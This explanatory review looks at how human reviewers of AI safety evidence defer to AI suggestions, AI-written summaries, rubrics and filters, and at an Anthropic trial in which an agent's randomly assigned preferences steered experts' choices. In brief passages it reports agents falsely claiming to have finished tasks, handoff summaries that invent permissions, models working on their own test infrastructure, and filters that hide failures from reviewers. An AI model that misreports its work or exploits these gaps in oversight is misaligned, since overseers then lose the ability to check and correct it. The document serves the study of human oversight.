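The type of error also made a large difference. People caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules. This would happen if people checked whether a figure matched the table but not whether it was the right kind of figure. But Beck and colleagues had no group working without suggestions, so the rule-based errors may have been hard for anyone to find.

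### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A reviewer can also decline to give a verdict. "I can't tell from this transcript" is useful in a safety review because the developer then knows to get more evidence or ask someone else. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro ran five experiments with 3,132 people to test whether people say this less often when an AI answer is available (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026).

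Participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that a language model was likely to make up, and the model they used was almost always wrong. They could therefore study how people respond to an available answer without mistaking that response for sensible reliance on a good source.

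In experiments 2 to 4, some participants also gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and received nothing for declining. The table shows how often people declined to answer.

| Experiment | How the AI's answer appeared | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a (314 people) | Live, on request | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b (310) | Saved answer, on request | No | 44% | 3% |
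| 2 (812) | Saved answer, on request | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | Saved answer, on request | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 (843) | Saved answer, on request | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | Saved answer, on request | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (853) | Automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

The effect was large every time, and about the same whether people asked for the AI's answer or simply saw it. Participants in Experiment 2 also rated their confidence, which may have encouraged guessing and could explain why fewer people declined to answer. Without money at stake, average confidence was 30 out of 100 without AI and 76 with it. Yet only 10% of the AI group's answers were correct, compared with 28% for the group without AI.

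Financial stakes helped a little. When mistakes cost them money, people requested the AI's answer less often, and those with access to AI gave more correct answers. But in experiment 4, even with money at stake, people who saw the AI's answer answered 14% of questions correctly and declined to answer 7%, so they got about 79% wrong, compared with about 34% for people without AI.

We can't predict from these numbers what would happen with a good assistant. If an AI is usually right, people should decline to answer less often, because they have a good reason to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether the effect is as strong with reliable advice. Film trivia is also very different from safety review. Still, a developer can easily compare how often reviewers choose "can't tell" with and without an assistant. If that share falls sharply while accuracy stays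 the same, reviewers are probably guessing on cases they would otherwise have passed on for more work.

### Experts working against the clock

Crowdworkers may have little reason to trust their own judgment over a model's. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, studied 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years of experience. The experts estimated what percentage of the cells in each of 20 tissue images were tumour cells. They did this first alone, then again at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate on screen. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second countdown.

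The AI made the experts more accurate on average. Without a countdown, their estimates were 13.6 percentage points from the reference value when they worked alone and 11.7 points with AI. With the countdown, the average error was 15.3 points alone and 12.2 with AI.

The experts also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was bad, although less than when it was good. Rosbach and colleagues modelled each final estimate as a weighted combination of the expert's earlier estimate and the AI's. The weights were 0.57 for the expert and 0.41 for the AI without a countdown, and 0.50 and 0.48 with one. Giving another opinion nearly equal weight can be reasonable, since averaging two imperfect estimates often improves accuracy, but here time pressure increased the AI's influence without making the AI any better.

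The experts' estimates improved on average, but more of their yes-or-no decisions got worse than better at the threshold for a common kind of DNA test. Laboratories need at least 25% tumour cells for this test, so an estimate on the wrong side of that threshold can lead to a bad decision. In 38 of 560 assisted judgments (about 7%), an expert moved from the right side to the wrong side along with the AI. In 29 cases, a correct AI estimate moved an expert from the wrong side to the right one.

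These harmful changes happened 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but the resulting estimates were further off under time pressure (27.8 points compared with 19.4). Some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people often give a different estimate when they see the same image again. A group that judged the images twice without AI would have shown how many.

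### Deference depends on the direction of the error

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, found that deference to AI was not uniform among 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10, which the researchers attributed at random to a human colleague or an AI. The suggested mark was always wrong. Some teachers saw work that deserved 8, so the suggestion was too harsh, and others saw work that deserved 2, so it was too lenient. A checklist showed which of the exercise's five parts were correct, which made the right mark fairly easy to work out.

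The teachers deferred more to an AI than to a colleague when the suggested mark was too harsh, but the source made no detectable difference when the mark was too lenient. After a harsh suggestion, their final marks were on average about 1.4 points from the fair mark if the suggestion came from a colleague and 1.6 if it came from an AI. The main statistical estimate of this difference is 0.30 points, or 22%.

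They did this even though they rated the AI as less able and less fair than a human grader. "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant", Megalokonomou told the psychology news site PsyPost, in Dolan (2026), *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. This seems to conflict with Beck and colleagues' finding that sceptical people catch more errors, but both can be true because a group can distrust AI on average and still miss some of its mistakes. Beck's study compares sceptics with enthusiasts who faced the same AI suggestions, while Goulas's compares an AI label with a human one.

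The teachers left almost half of a three-point error in place even when they thought a colleague had made it. A second human reviewer who reads the first reviewer's verdict before judging may lose some independence in the same way, even with no AI involved.

An AI grader can wrongly flag a model or wrongly clear it, and reviewers may be good at correcting one of these mistakes but poor at correcting the other. Developers should test each separately, because a single correction rate would hide the difference.

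A low rate of changes doesn't by itself show deference either, since reviewers may leave an answer alone because it is good. *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (2023) compared first readings of heart ultrasounds prepared for cardiologists by sonographers and by AI. The cardiologists made substantial changes less often when the AI had prepared the reading, but they were also faster and more consistent with earlier clinical assessments.

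### Does judging first help?

The obvious remedy is *judge-first review*, in which the reviewer records a verdict before seeing the AI's and may then revise it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) is usually cited for the claim that this reduces over-reliance. It proposes "cognitive forcing functions", interface steps that make people think about a problem before they accept a machine's advice. Xu and colleagues cite it among several studies in which a well-designed interface reduced over-reliance. Judging first plausibly helps because someone who has already formed a view can compare it with the AI's answer.

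*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) used this order to study an AI that scores teaching videos. Twelve people with teaching experience rated 12 videos on ten qualities, from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could change their own ratings. The researchers had altered some of the AI's scores by at least two points. They had warned participants that the AI could be wrong, but had not told them about the altered scores.

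The experts clearly disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught 55% of the errors that were four points off and 29% of those that were two points off. Yet they changed only 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error, and 17% after seeing a correct score.

When the experts spotted an error in the AI's answer, they were often right to leave their rating unchanged, because they had already rated the videos without AI and the rating was their own earlier judgment. The weakness is that the final ratings alone don't show which of the AI's errors the experts noticed and which they missed. A developer who wants to know whether reviewers are catching the AI's mistakes has to ask them about the AI's answer separately.

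Seeing the AI's scores may also have made the experts more accurate. On scores that the researchers hadn't altered, the experts' average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. However, the person who set the reference scores had seen the AI's comments, and the improvement shrinks to between 0.05 and 0.10 points when the reference comes only from the experts' first ratings. Also, no group rated the videos twice without AI for comparison. A more persuasive example is a video that placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts initially accepted its explanation as essentially correct, but the AI caught the mistake.

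The strongest test of judge-first review here is a randomised trial with a disappointing result. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 physicians (including 18 final-year medical students) to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened and recorded a verdict, then saw the AI's answer and gave a final verdict.

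The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier testing, then made it progressively worse. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. In the last block, the display also showed a visual trace from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

Final accuracy across both groups fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Judging first didn't prevent the decline. In the last block, the judge-first group was right on 52% of recordings, compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI's answer first.

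That gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely. The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2 to 27 points. The groups changed differently over the four blocks, but their overall average accuracy was almost the same. The trial therefore gives good reason to doubt that judging first protects the final verdict, but only weak evidence that it makes the verdict less accurate. The last block was also an extreme case, because the AI was wrong every time and people would be unlikely to keep using such an AI for long.

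The accuracy of the judge-first group's first verdicts stayed about level while the AI deteriorated, and from the second block onwards these verdicts were more accurate than the final ones. The physicians could still hear the difference between normal and abnormal hearts, but many gave up a correct answer when the AI contradicted them.

Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants doubted themselves before they doubted the AI. Participants' confidence in their first verdicts had dropped by the third block, but their trust in the AI did not clearly drop until the fourth. The AI's advertised accuracy of 96% may have contributed to this. At the end, only 12.5% of participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when asked directly about changes.

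The experts in *EduPanel* mostly kept their ratings, while the physicians in the heart-sound trial often gave up correct verdicts. The two studies differ in too many ways to show why. One possible reason is that *EduPanel* warned its raters that the AI could be wrong and made them assess its answer, while the physicians were told mainly that theirs was very accurate. A trial that varied only the warning could test this.

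### Why only the first verdict is independent

A verdict revised after seeing the AI's answer is no longer a separate check, even when revising improves accuracy. This is clearest with yes-or-no questions, where a reviewer who already agrees with the AI has little reason to change, so almost every revision replaces the reviewer's answer with the AI's. Revising can therefore correct the reviewer's mistakes, but it can hardly ever catch an AI mistake that the first verdict missed.

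Suppose a reviewer working alone is right on 80% of 1,000 items, and the reviewer's errors are independent of the AI's. After seeing the AI's answers, the reviewer switches to the AI's answer in half of the cases where they disagree.

| | AI right on 90% of items | AI right on 50% of items |
|---|---|---|
| Right first verdicts | 800 | 800 |
| Wrong first verdicts that the AI contradicts | 180 | 100 |
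| Right first verdicts that the AI contradicts | 80 | 400 |
| Right final verdicts | 850 | 650 |
| Correction rate, first verdicts | 80% | 80% |
| Correction rate, final verdicts | 40% | 40% |

With the better AI, revising raises the reviewer's accuracy from 80% to 85%, but it cuts the share of the AI's errors they catch from 80% to 40% and raises the joint-error ratio from 1 to 4. With the worse AI, the reviewer also becomes less accurate, much as the physicians did. A reviewer who gives way to the AI equally often whether it is right or wrong will gain accuracy only if the AI is more accurate than they are. Reviewers can do better by giving way mainly when the AI is right, but they then need to recognise its mistakes, and the experiments with wrong suggestions cast doubt on their ability to do so.

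Numerical scores behave in the same way. If w is the weight a reviewer gives to the AI's number, then:

final score = (1 − w) × first score + w × AI's score

If the reviewer and the AI make unrelated errors of similar size, centred on zero, the effect of seeing the AI's answer can be calculated. At w = 0.44, which is close to the weight the pathologists gave the AI over all the images, the typical error is about 29% smaller in the final score than in the first. But the correlation between the reviewer's error and the AI's rises from 0 in the first score to about 0.62 in the final one. The final score is therefore more accurate but much less useful for testing the AI.

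A developer can therefore use the reviewer's first and final verdicts for different purposes. The final verdict may be the better label if the assistant is good. The first verdict belongs in a correction rate or a joint-error ratio, and the system has to save it before showing the AI's answer and prevent later edits. Comparing the two shows how often the AI changed the reviewer's mind and, on items with a known answer, whether the change was for the better.

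The AI's answers on earlier items can influence a reviewer's first verdict on a new item, even before the reviewer sees any AI output about it. In the heart-sound trial, participants became less confident in their first verdicts as they went on, even though those verdicts were no less accurate. If a developer gives more weight to confident reviewers, the AI could indirectly influence the result, because reviewers who remember disagreeing with it may be less confident.

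The trial also had no group that worked entirely without AI, so it couldn't show how knowing that an AI's answer is coming affects people's first verdict. Knowing this might make them less careful, or more careful because they expect a comparison.

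## Reviewing from summaries, evidence and samples that AI has prepared

A reviewer can record a verdict before seeing the AI's and still depend on AI, because an AI may have prepared the material they read. For instance, if a summary doesn't mention that a file was deleted, a reviewer relying on it will miss the deletion even if they see no proposed label. Hiding the AI's verdict protects against anchoring but doesn't restore what the summary omitted.

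### Evidence without a verdict

The most detailed test of AI-prepared material is the fact-checking study *Human-AI Complementarity*, which used 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to real users. For each sentence, an AI checker listed the factual claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran the checker 50 times per sentence and treated the level of agreement between runs as its confidence.

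The checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and crowdworkers without it were right on 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the checker was right on only 60.5%, while a majority vote of unaided raters was right on 71.3%. Jain and colleagues compared ten groups of raters, averaging 72 people each, on these sentences because a developer would most want people to check sentences like them. All the raters could search the web, and nine groups also saw some of the checker's output. The table covers eight of the groups.

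| What raters saw from the checker | Accuracy on all 280 | When the checker was right | When the checker was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | 68.7% | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | 73.3% | Rose to 79.3% | 64.0%, no clear change |
| Verdict alone | No clear change | Rose | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | No clear change | Rose | Fell |
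| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8%, no clear change | Rose to 86% | Fell |
| The same, plus confidence | No clear change | Rose to 84% | Fell |
| Two outputs arguing for opposite verdicts | 64.9%, no clear change | No clear change | No clear change |

Raters relied too much on the checker when its verdict appeared with its reasoning or its confidence. Search results with selected quotations were the only display that clearly raised overall accuracy, possibly because the checker sometimes found good evidence but drew the wrong conclusion from it, and a rater who saw only the evidence could still reach the right one. Every assisted group saw warnings that the material could be misleading. In a separate test, a bonus for accuracy didn't reduce over-reliance on the display with quotations, reasoning and a verdict.

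The benefit may not last. When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice, unaided accuracy across all 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer made a clear difference on the low-confidence sentences, and raters were less accurate with the fullest display than without help. A developer's regular reviewers are probably more like these practised raters than the beginners.

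AI-selected evidence can still mislead if the assistant misses or leaves out a source that contradicts a claim. The raters could notice such a gap because they could run their own searches. A safety reviewer who receives ten passages from a transcript can do the same only if they also have the full transcript and time to look through it.

### Explanations and critiques

An explanation can mislead through framing even if everything in it is true. Suppose an assistant explains that an agent deleted some log files because the disk was full. The reviewer can confirm that the disk was full, but may not think to ask whether the logs recorded a failed test, because the explanation includes no other possible reason for the deletion.

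In Jain and colleagues' experiment, displays with reasoning but no verdict helped raters when the checker was right and did no clear harm when it was wrong. Reasoning seems safer without a verdict, although a reader can often guess the verdict from it. Showing opposing arguments avoided over-reliance but didn't help raters when the checker was right. This was a weak test of debate, because the researchers hadn't trained the model to argue both sides, and raters had about twice as much to read as in the next-longest display.

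A critique lists the flaws an AI has found in a piece of work. A reviewer can reject an invented flaw by checking the relevant passage, but the critique won't point to flaws the AI missed, and a list of small problems may suggest that the AI has already searched for large ones. Critiques can still be useful. CriticGPT, a model that OpenAI trained to find bugs in code, outperformed individual people in a 2024 study that Jain and colleagues discuss. But people working with CriticGPT did no better than it did alone, which suggests that they added little to what it found.

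### What summaries leave out

Reviewers most want a summary when a transcript is long, which is also when they are least able to check one. Every sentence in a summary can be accurate even if the summary omits a crucial condition, and an omission leaves no text to inspect, as Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs note in *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026).

Some of the best measurements of errors in AI summaries come from medicine, where clinicians can compare a summary with the patient's record. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions but only 5 unsupported statements. The difference was much smaller in an evaluation of GPT-4's emergency department summaries, of which 47% had omissions and 42% had unsupported statements.

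Lin and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital stays, then used a detector to list ten likely omissions from each summary. At least one of two doctors confirmed an average of 5.6 of the ten as clinically meaningful. The count is generous because one doctor's agreement was enough and an AI-written note explained the context of each candidate. But it leaves out any omissions that the detector ranked below the top ten.

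Summaries can also overstate results by leaving out the details that limit them. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models made broader claims than the originals, even when instructed to be accurate, and three did so in 26% to 73% of cases. The odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in AI summaries as in human ones. A summary would make the same mistake if it included the claim that a model "resists manipulation" when the safety test covered only short conversations in English. The reviewer could notice this by comparing the claim with the test's description, but not from the summary alone.

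These models are now fairly old, and not every comparison favours people. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared models' answers about research papers with those of experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers contained nothing invented and included 51 points that the papers supported but the experts had left out. Most of the models' omissions were minor, except on questions about methods, where their answers often failed to consider sample size or possible errors in the papers. Such omissions are a problem for someone reviewing evaluation results, who also needs to find flaws in the test.

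A polished summary may also seem complete to an expert. In *Ten Headache Specialists versus Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Literature Summarization* (2026), reviewers mentioned an "absence of errors and omissions" as a feature of summaries they suspected AI had written. Their comments suggest that reviewers may take a lack of visible mistakes as a sign of completeness, but don't establish whether anything was missing.

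### Summaries of what an agent did

In *Write Once, Check Many*, Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues (2026) tested summaries of material much closer to what a safety reviewer reads. One model read each agent's transcript and wrote a factual record of its actions, without knowing which rules anyone would later check. A second model then used the record to judge whether the agent had broken a particular rule, such as a ban on emailing people the user hadn't mentioned.

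The second model was at least as accurate with a prose record as with the full transcript on all eight sets of rules, and clearly more accurate on four. Using a record to check a long transcript against eight rules took about a fifth as much text processing, including the processing needed to write the record. A short record can make the relevant action easier to find.

But the records lost details that some rules depended on. Among 611 actions involving a recipient, an amount or a file, prose records kept that detail with the action in 71% of cases, compared with only 30% for records with fixed headings. In one fixed-heading record, the writer combined ten purchases into a single line and left out the amount needed to check a spending limit.

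The prose records did worse than full transcripts when the evidence was in long files or command outputs. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the second model scored 0.77 with the records and 0.90 with the transcripts. Records also did worse on rules that depended on what a message said, such as a ban on sharing private information. Nagarajan and colleagues tested AI readers rather than people, but people can't recover a detail missing from the record either, no matter how many of them read it. The researchers recommend that a person review the full transcript before any decision with serious consequences.

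The problem is worse if the agent under review wrote the summary. *MCAIR* (2026) uses the term "Agent Completion Unfaithfulness" for cases where an agent fails a task but reports success. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) reports OpenAI's finding that GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished an impossible coding task in 29% of samples.

Agents on long tasks also write handoff summaries, which replace earlier parts of the record when it becomes too long for the model to process. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found that a small share of these summaries included a permission nobody had given the agent. A reviewer who starts from such a summary may mistake a forbidden action for an authorised one. If the developer has kept the original record, checking it would reveal the mistake.

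Software can help find omissions, but someone or something still has to decide which facts matter. *COVERAGE-TRACE* changes one fact in the source and measures how much this lowers the probability a model assigns to the summary. This method was better than those that examined only the text at telling whether a summary included the fact, but a person has to choose the fact first. Lin and colleagues instead trained their detector on what clinicians had included in past summaries. Such a detector can flag missing details, but it may miss a new kind of problem that earlier writers never recorded.

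### Scoring rules that AI has drafted

Graders often work from a *rubric*, a list of criteria for judging an answer. If an AI drafts the rubric, a person who grades every answer without seeing the AI's opinion of it can still miss a flaw because no criterion covers it.

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured how much AI-written rubrics leave out. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers that were hard to judge, often because the worse answer was longer or better formatted. People wrote criteria for each task from the instruction alone. Five automatic methods recovered between 26% and 54% of these criteria, and most of the criteria the methods produced matched none of the human ones.

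The missing criteria greatly affected the verdicts. Seven models chose the better answer 47% to 60% of the time with criteria they had written themselves, and 73% to 85% with the human criteria. The gap was especially large on safety questions, where the accuracy of one method using Gemini 3 Flash rose from 25% to 91%.

One task was to write code that could translate every possible database query from one language into another, which wasn't realistic. The human rubric required the answer to acknowledge this. The AI-written rubric left that out and required particular software tools instead, so the AI judge preferred an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case over one that acknowledged its limits. A developer who trained a model on these verdicts would reward it for overclaiming.

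Human graders might do better than the AI judges when given a poor rubric, because they can notice problems it leaves out. The comparison also favours human criteria somewhat, since human preferences determined the right answers. Better drafting may help too. *RubricArmor* (2026) gives an example in which a refined AI rubric catches a factual error that a less complete one missed. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, neither generating more criteria nor repeatedly refining them made much difference.

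If the same model drafts a second rubric, it may omit the same criteria as the first. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes research in which rubrics were consistent within a model but differed considerably between models. Comparing rubrics from unrelated models could therefore reveal some missing criteria, though not those that all the models omit.

Reviewers are more likely to notice a missing criterion if they list what matters before opening the AI's draft. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* similarly recommends that experts decide what information an answer needs and that an AI search the answers for it. Reviewers will need to revise their own list too, because people refine their criteria as they grade and some problems show up only in the answers.

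### Items that never reach a person

Developers can't have people read everything, so an AI often chooses which items they review. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, accepting an AI checker's confident answers and sending the other 280 sentences to unaided people raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. Accuracy reached 91.3% when people also saw the checker's quotations, though some of them had practised in earlier rounds.

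But the published percentages imply that the checker was wrong on about 236 sentences, and only about 111 of these were among the 280. Reviewers never saw the other 125 errors, more than half of the total, so even perfect reviewers could have raised overall accuracy to only 93.5%. The researchers could count the unseen errors because they had reference answers for all 1,918 sentences. A developer reviewing new material wouldn't have those answers.

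Suppose an AI filter searches 10,000 test transcripts and sends 200 to a person. The person reads each one in full, without AI help, and correctly identifies all 60 failures among them. The table shows three possibilities for the 9,800 transcripts that nobody reads.

| Failures among the 200 | Failures among the other 9,800 | Share of all failures found |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 100% |
| 60 | 40 | 60% |
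| 60 | 400 | 13% |

The reader's experience is identical in all three cases. They see the same 200 transcripts, make no mistakes and would get a perfect score if someone checked their work. The share of failures found is:

share of failures the filter passes on × share of those the reader catches

Testing the reader measures only the second number. If the filter detects broken rules but not subtle deception, the queue could contain no deceptive transcripts, and the developer might conclude that the model doesn't deceive people. A larger queue would help only if it included the kinds of failure that the filter misses. Estimating the first number requires checking transcripts outside the queue, for example ones chosen at random.

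Researchers face the same limit when they measure rare behaviour. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, two AI readers confirmed an invented restriction in 1.2% to 2.4% of an agent's handoff summaries. They read only the summaries that a set of rules had flagged, so the true rate could be higher.

### Models that help to build their own tests

A model can also affect what people see by working on the software that tests it. Anthropic staff, for example, used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively to "debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues under time pressure". The company disclosed this in the model's February 2026 system card, a public report on its testing.

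The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence the systems meant to measure its capabilities. It didn't consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6, because it thought the model's training was unlikely to produce dangerous, coherent misaligned goals and had found no evidence of them. It also warned that teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

The lack of evidence is less reassuring if it comes from tests the model helped to repair. Anthropic also had evidence from other sources, including outside testers and an internal team that critiqued its capability reports. Even so, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz complained in his review, *Claude Opus 4.6*, that most of the card consisted of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision.

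Even a model with no hidden goals could distort the evidence by mistake. For example, it might fix a crash by discarding any test run that lasts too long. If bad behaviour tends to appear late in long runs, reviewers would read complete, genuine transcripts, but most of the failures would be missing from the sample. They couldn't tell this from the transcripts, but someone could discover it by reviewing the code change or checking how many runs the software had discarded.

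Bowkis and colleagues suggest a subtler mistake, in which an AI agent names a test file "scheming_test.py". The model under test could see the name and realise what the test is for. A human researcher would be unlikely to choose such a name, so a reviewer might not think to look for it.

### Combining many results into one safety conclusion

A reviewer who judges a model's overall safety has to combine many results, and the conclusion can be wrong even if each result is sound. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute consider a future in which AI agents do much of the research on whether the next model is safe. People or agents then combine the findings into an estimate of the probability that the model is scheming, meaning it pursues a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents doing the research aren't trying to sabotage it.

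Imagine that the agents produce ten papers, each with some evidence that the next model isn't scheming. If all ten rely on the same unproven theory of how models behave, they provide much less reassurance than ten independent papers would. To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose that a reviewer initially thinks there is a 20% chance of scheming, and that each paper's result is twice as likely if the model isn't scheming:

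- If the papers are independent, the odds of scheming halve ten times, and the probability falls to about 0.02%, or 1 in 4,100.
- If a shared assumption makes all ten papers worth no more than one, the odds halve once, and the probability is about 11%, or 1 in 9.

The reviewer could read all ten papers without AI help, find no mistakes and still be far too confident. To notice the problem, they have to compare the papers' assumptions. That can be difficult, because results may depend on one another as a group even when no two appear related.

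Bowkis and colleagues expect shared assumptions to be a bigger problem in AI-generated research than in human research. The agents may share weights and training data, and they can produce far more papers than people can examine closely. Training them on human approval could also leave mainly the errors that reviewers don't notice. These are arguments rather than measurements, and using different models might reduce the overlap in errors. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, two models made none of the same errors about research papers, though there were few errors to compare.

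An agent can make the evidence manageable by choosing a few key papers for people to examine closely. With fewer papers, reviewers can more easily work out which assumptions the papers share. But their conclusion then depends on the agent's judgment about which papers matter, and they can't tell from its selection whether it left out a paper that would have changed their minds.

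## Judgment calls made while working with an AI agent

Choosing which papers matter most is a judgment call, and two careful reviewers could choose differently without either being wrong. Reviewing a model's test results involves many such calls. For example, when a developer tests whether a new model sabotages code, someone has to decide whether a failed attempt counts as sabotage, and whether to compare the model with its predecessor or with a fixed limit. Either answer to each question is defensible, and the choice may determine whether the model passes.

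Reviewers can make judgment calls while working with an AI agent that opens the files, writes the analysis code and gives advice. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that the expert still makes the decisions that matter. Error measures such as correction rates and joint-error ratios can't test this assumption because they require items with a known right answer.

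### Measuring influence without a right answer

Agreement between a reviewer and an agent doesn't show that the agent influenced the reviewer. If 80% of analysts would choose a certain statistical method anyway, 80% will agree with an agent that recommends it, even if the agent changes no one's mind.

Researchers can solve this problem by setting the agent's preference at random. A coin flip gives half of the analysts an agent that favours option A and the other half an agent that favours option B. The two groups should otherwise be alike on average, so any difference in how often they choose A, beyond what chance would produce, comes from the agent:

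flip rate = share choosing A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when the agent favours B

If the agent has no influence and 80% of analysts prefer A, then 80% of both groups will choose A. Analysts will match their agent 80% of the time in one group and 20% in the other, which averages 50%. So 50% is the benchmark for no influence, even when one option is much more popular. With groups of equal size, the flip rate is twice the share of analysts who match their agent, minus one. It is 0 when half match and 100 points when all do.

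Calculating the flip rate doesn't require knowing which option is better. The rate doesn't show that following the agent did harm, since a busy analyst might sensibly accept either of two good options. The problem arises when a developer counts the analyst's choice as a second opinion.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin used this design in *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, a randomised trial that Anthropic published in October 2026. They asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a programme or treatment changed, to analyse data for a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to extend its voluntary advisory service for members to every farm or discontinue it. The board would continue only if the service raised productivity by about 3% to 4%, but it hadn't defined productivity.

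The analysts worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. For each of four analytical decisions and the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. Hidden instructions told the agent to treat that preference as its own, raise it at the relevant point and make the strongest case the data allowed. They also barred it from lying, inventing data or hiding unfavourable results, but let it change its position if the evidence clearly pointed the other way. The analysts didn't know about the coin flips.

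The experts chose the agent's option 86% of the time across the four analytical decisions. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists the options, and *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (新智元, a Chinese technology outlet, 2026) gives the rate for each decision.

| Decision | The two options | Chose the agent's option |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
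| How to weight the farms | Each farm equally, or by how much it produces | 90% |
| How to compare farms | Changes over time in enrolled and other farms, or levels adjusted for other differences | 82% |
| Which farms to cover | Enrolled farms, or the full membership | 81% |

The flip rate was 72 points, with a 95% interval of 60 to 83. Unless some analysts deliberately went against the agent, about 72% of these decisions would have been different if the coin had landed the other way.

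Analysts who had already formed an opinion were only partly protected from the agent's influence. In the 38 cases where an analyst had taken a side before the agent gave its view, the analyst switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed, a difference of 53 percentage points before rounding. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan before giving the plan to the agent. The agent wrote the code, then argued for a different choice on two of the decisions. The analyst replied, "Okay, let use you recomendation".

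On 77% of decisions, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, so most decisions never became a disagreement. According to the German trade site KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the researchers think many analysts had no opinion at that point. On 39% of decisions, analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option, so an analyst could hear a sound and honest argument without learning of an equally sound one against it.

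### How the analysis settled the recommendation

The agent's preference had a weaker direct effect on the final recommendation. Analysts recommended rolling out the service 54% of the time when the agent favoured it and 36% when the agent opposed it. The estimated effect is 17 percentage points, with a p-value of 0.069. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold. The trial also tested whether the agent could lead analysts to make recommendations that contradicted their own estimates. That effect was 23 points but is even less certain, with a p-value of 0.110.

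The analysts did not fully control the decision that mattered, because the agent had already influenced the choices that produced the estimate, and each of those choices could move it by several percentage points. In a hypothetical case, the service might appear to raise yield per hectare by 6% but yield per unit of cost by only 2%. An analyst who accepts the agent's preferred measure could then apply the board's 3% to 4% rule faithfully and still reach a conclusion determined by the coin flip.

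The data fit this explanation. In an exploratory analysis (one the researchers hadn't registered as a main test), the agent's assigned preferences alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to roll out or discontinue, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

A safety reviewer who signs off on a conclusion can be in the same position. Checking that a sabotage rate is below the limit is simple once someone has decided what counts as sabotage. KIberblick points out that reviewers who look only for errors won't find this kind of influence, because nothing in the work is wrong.

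### Limits of the trial

The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 analysts had started. Registering a plan in advance stops researchers from choosing whichever comparison gives the best result, and late registration weakens that protection. This matters mainly for the borderline result on the final recommendation, where a different test could have moved the p-value in either direction. The 72-point flip rate is too large for a convenient choice of method to explain.

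The agent had instructions to advocate, which probably made it more persistent than an ordinary assistant. The trial used a single task with synthetic data. The analysts knew the methods but were new to farming, and nearly a third had two years or less of experience in analysis. A safety researcher who has studied sabotage tests for years may have firmer views on how to count them.

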